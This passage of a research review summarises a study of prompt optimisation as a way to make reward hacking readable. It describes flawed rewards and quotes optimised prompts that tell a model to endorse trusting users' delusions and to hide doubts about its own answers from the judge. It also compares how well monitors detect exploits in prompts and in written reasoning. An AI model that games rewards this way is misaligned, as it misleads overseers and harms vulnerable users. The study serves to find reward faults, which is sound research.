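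Replacing the reward model with an edited rubric would also remove any useful preferences that the rubric had failed to capture and add the judge's misreadings. A comparison with the original reward model would mix these changes with the effect of the edit, so the experiment needs a policy trained on the unedited rubric. Gaebler and colleagues have released the data and the 445 sets of fine-tuned parameters from their experiments, so other researchers can look for side effects of the edits they made.

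### Learning stored as text

Even a perfect description of the reward would not show what a model learns from it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) try to make the learned strategy itself readable. They rewrite the model's system prompt to increase its reward, without changing its parameters.

The method, called GEPA, uses two language models. The executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt. The optimiser, a stronger model such as Gemini 3 Pro, reads the tasks, responses and rewards and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt gets a higher average reward on the same batch, the software tests it on 50 other tasks and adds it to a pool. GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, which keeps a single early success from dominating the search. At the end, it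 returns the prompt with the highest average reward.

Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward is for following it. On the other half, the reward is for the correct answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional ideas. Summaries of past chats show whether they trust AI uncritically or are sceptical of it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users and responding sensibly to the sceptical ones.
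- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge reads this list, so admitting a flaw can lower the score.

Many of the resulting prompts described the exploit in plain English. One prompt for the sycophancy task divided users into believers and sceptics and told the executor never to debunk a believer's idea. With this prompt, the executor endorsed the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time. A prompt for the word chains included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

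For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning. For responses that used an exploit, GPT-5 then checked whether the prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, revealed it. Among models that exploited the reward often, GPT-5 found the exploit more often in the prompts than in the reasoning on all three tasks. But the size of the gap depends on the checker. For the models that were sycophantic most often, GPT-5 found the exploit in 45% of the reasoning texts, while the researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%.

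The comparison may also favour prompts because most of the runs told the optimiser to write down reward hacks. Without that instruction, the results for hinted questions were almost the same. On the other two tasks, the optimiser found the exploit much less often, and only one run on each produced a hacking rate above 60%. In the one such run on the word chain task, the prompts revealed the exploit in 32% of cases, compared with 93% for prompts from runs with the instruction and 1% for the reasoning of trained models. The prompts still revealed the exploit more often than written reasoning did, but one run is little evidence of how large the difference is.

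### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Editing a prompt changes the model's behaviour without retraining. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the instructions that caused hacking and keep the rest, as a person might. The table shows the results for word chains. True reward measures what the researchers actually wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
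| Before editing | 47% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 25% | 0.49 |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 43% | 0.41 |

With the general definition, Gemini often kept instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. So a reader may need to know the task's purpose to recognise a strategy as an exploit, even when it is written in plain language.

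Some prompts also cause hacking indirectly. One told the executor to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice such odd instructions, but did not test this with people.

### Would ordinary training learn the same strategies?

There is some evidence that optimised prompts can recover what a reward encourages. In the sycophancy task, the optimised prompts often instructed the executor to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals. One of the judge's criteria for these users rewards suggesting that they talk to a human. The optimiser received only overall scores, so it found this part of the reward without access to the criteria.

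But a prompt that earns a high reward doesn't necessarily describe a policy trained on that reward. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much as reinforcement learning did, so the trained policies had learned something the prompts didn't capture. A prompt also doesn't need to mention behaviour the executor already shows. In an early version of the word chain task, the executor rarely criticised its own answers under any prompt, so GEPA's prompts didn't need an instruction against self-criticism.

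An optimiser's prompt may also omit traits that ordinary training would spread without rewarding them. In the earlier stent example, compliments spread because they happened to accompany rewarded questions about location. An optimiser could write "ask where the patient lives" and leave out compliments, since they don't increase the reward. A developer who read that prompt would not learn that ordinary training might make the policy more flattering.

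The executor may also fail to follow its prompt. In one version of the hinted questions, repeating an answer from earlier in the conversation earned the reward, but the user's message said not to rely on that answer. Removing that instruction raised one prompt's average reward from 0.69 to 0.87. The prompt had described the exploit correctly, but the executor hadn't used it consistently.

To bring the prompt closer to what training produces, Biddulph and Carroll also gave the optimiser responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This raised the average reward on word chains by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, but made no statistically significant difference on the other tasks. They describe the result as distilling the trained model's behaviour into a prompt. They measured only reward and hacking, though, and two models can match on both while behaving differently in other ways.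 A better test would give the prompted and trained models the same new questions, including some unlike those in training, and compare their answers.

Prompt optimisation may be more useful for finding faults in a reward before training. It needed 20 to 160 times fewer responses from the executor than reinforcement learning. A developer could run it on the stent rubric with the judge intended for training. If the best prompt told the executor to mention regional guidelines but not to ask where the patient lives, the developer would have reason to suspect that the judge was misapplying the location criterion. A prompt that showed no sign of an exploit would be less informative, because reinforcement learning might still find one that GEPA missed. The experiments also covered only one executor and only simple exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning.
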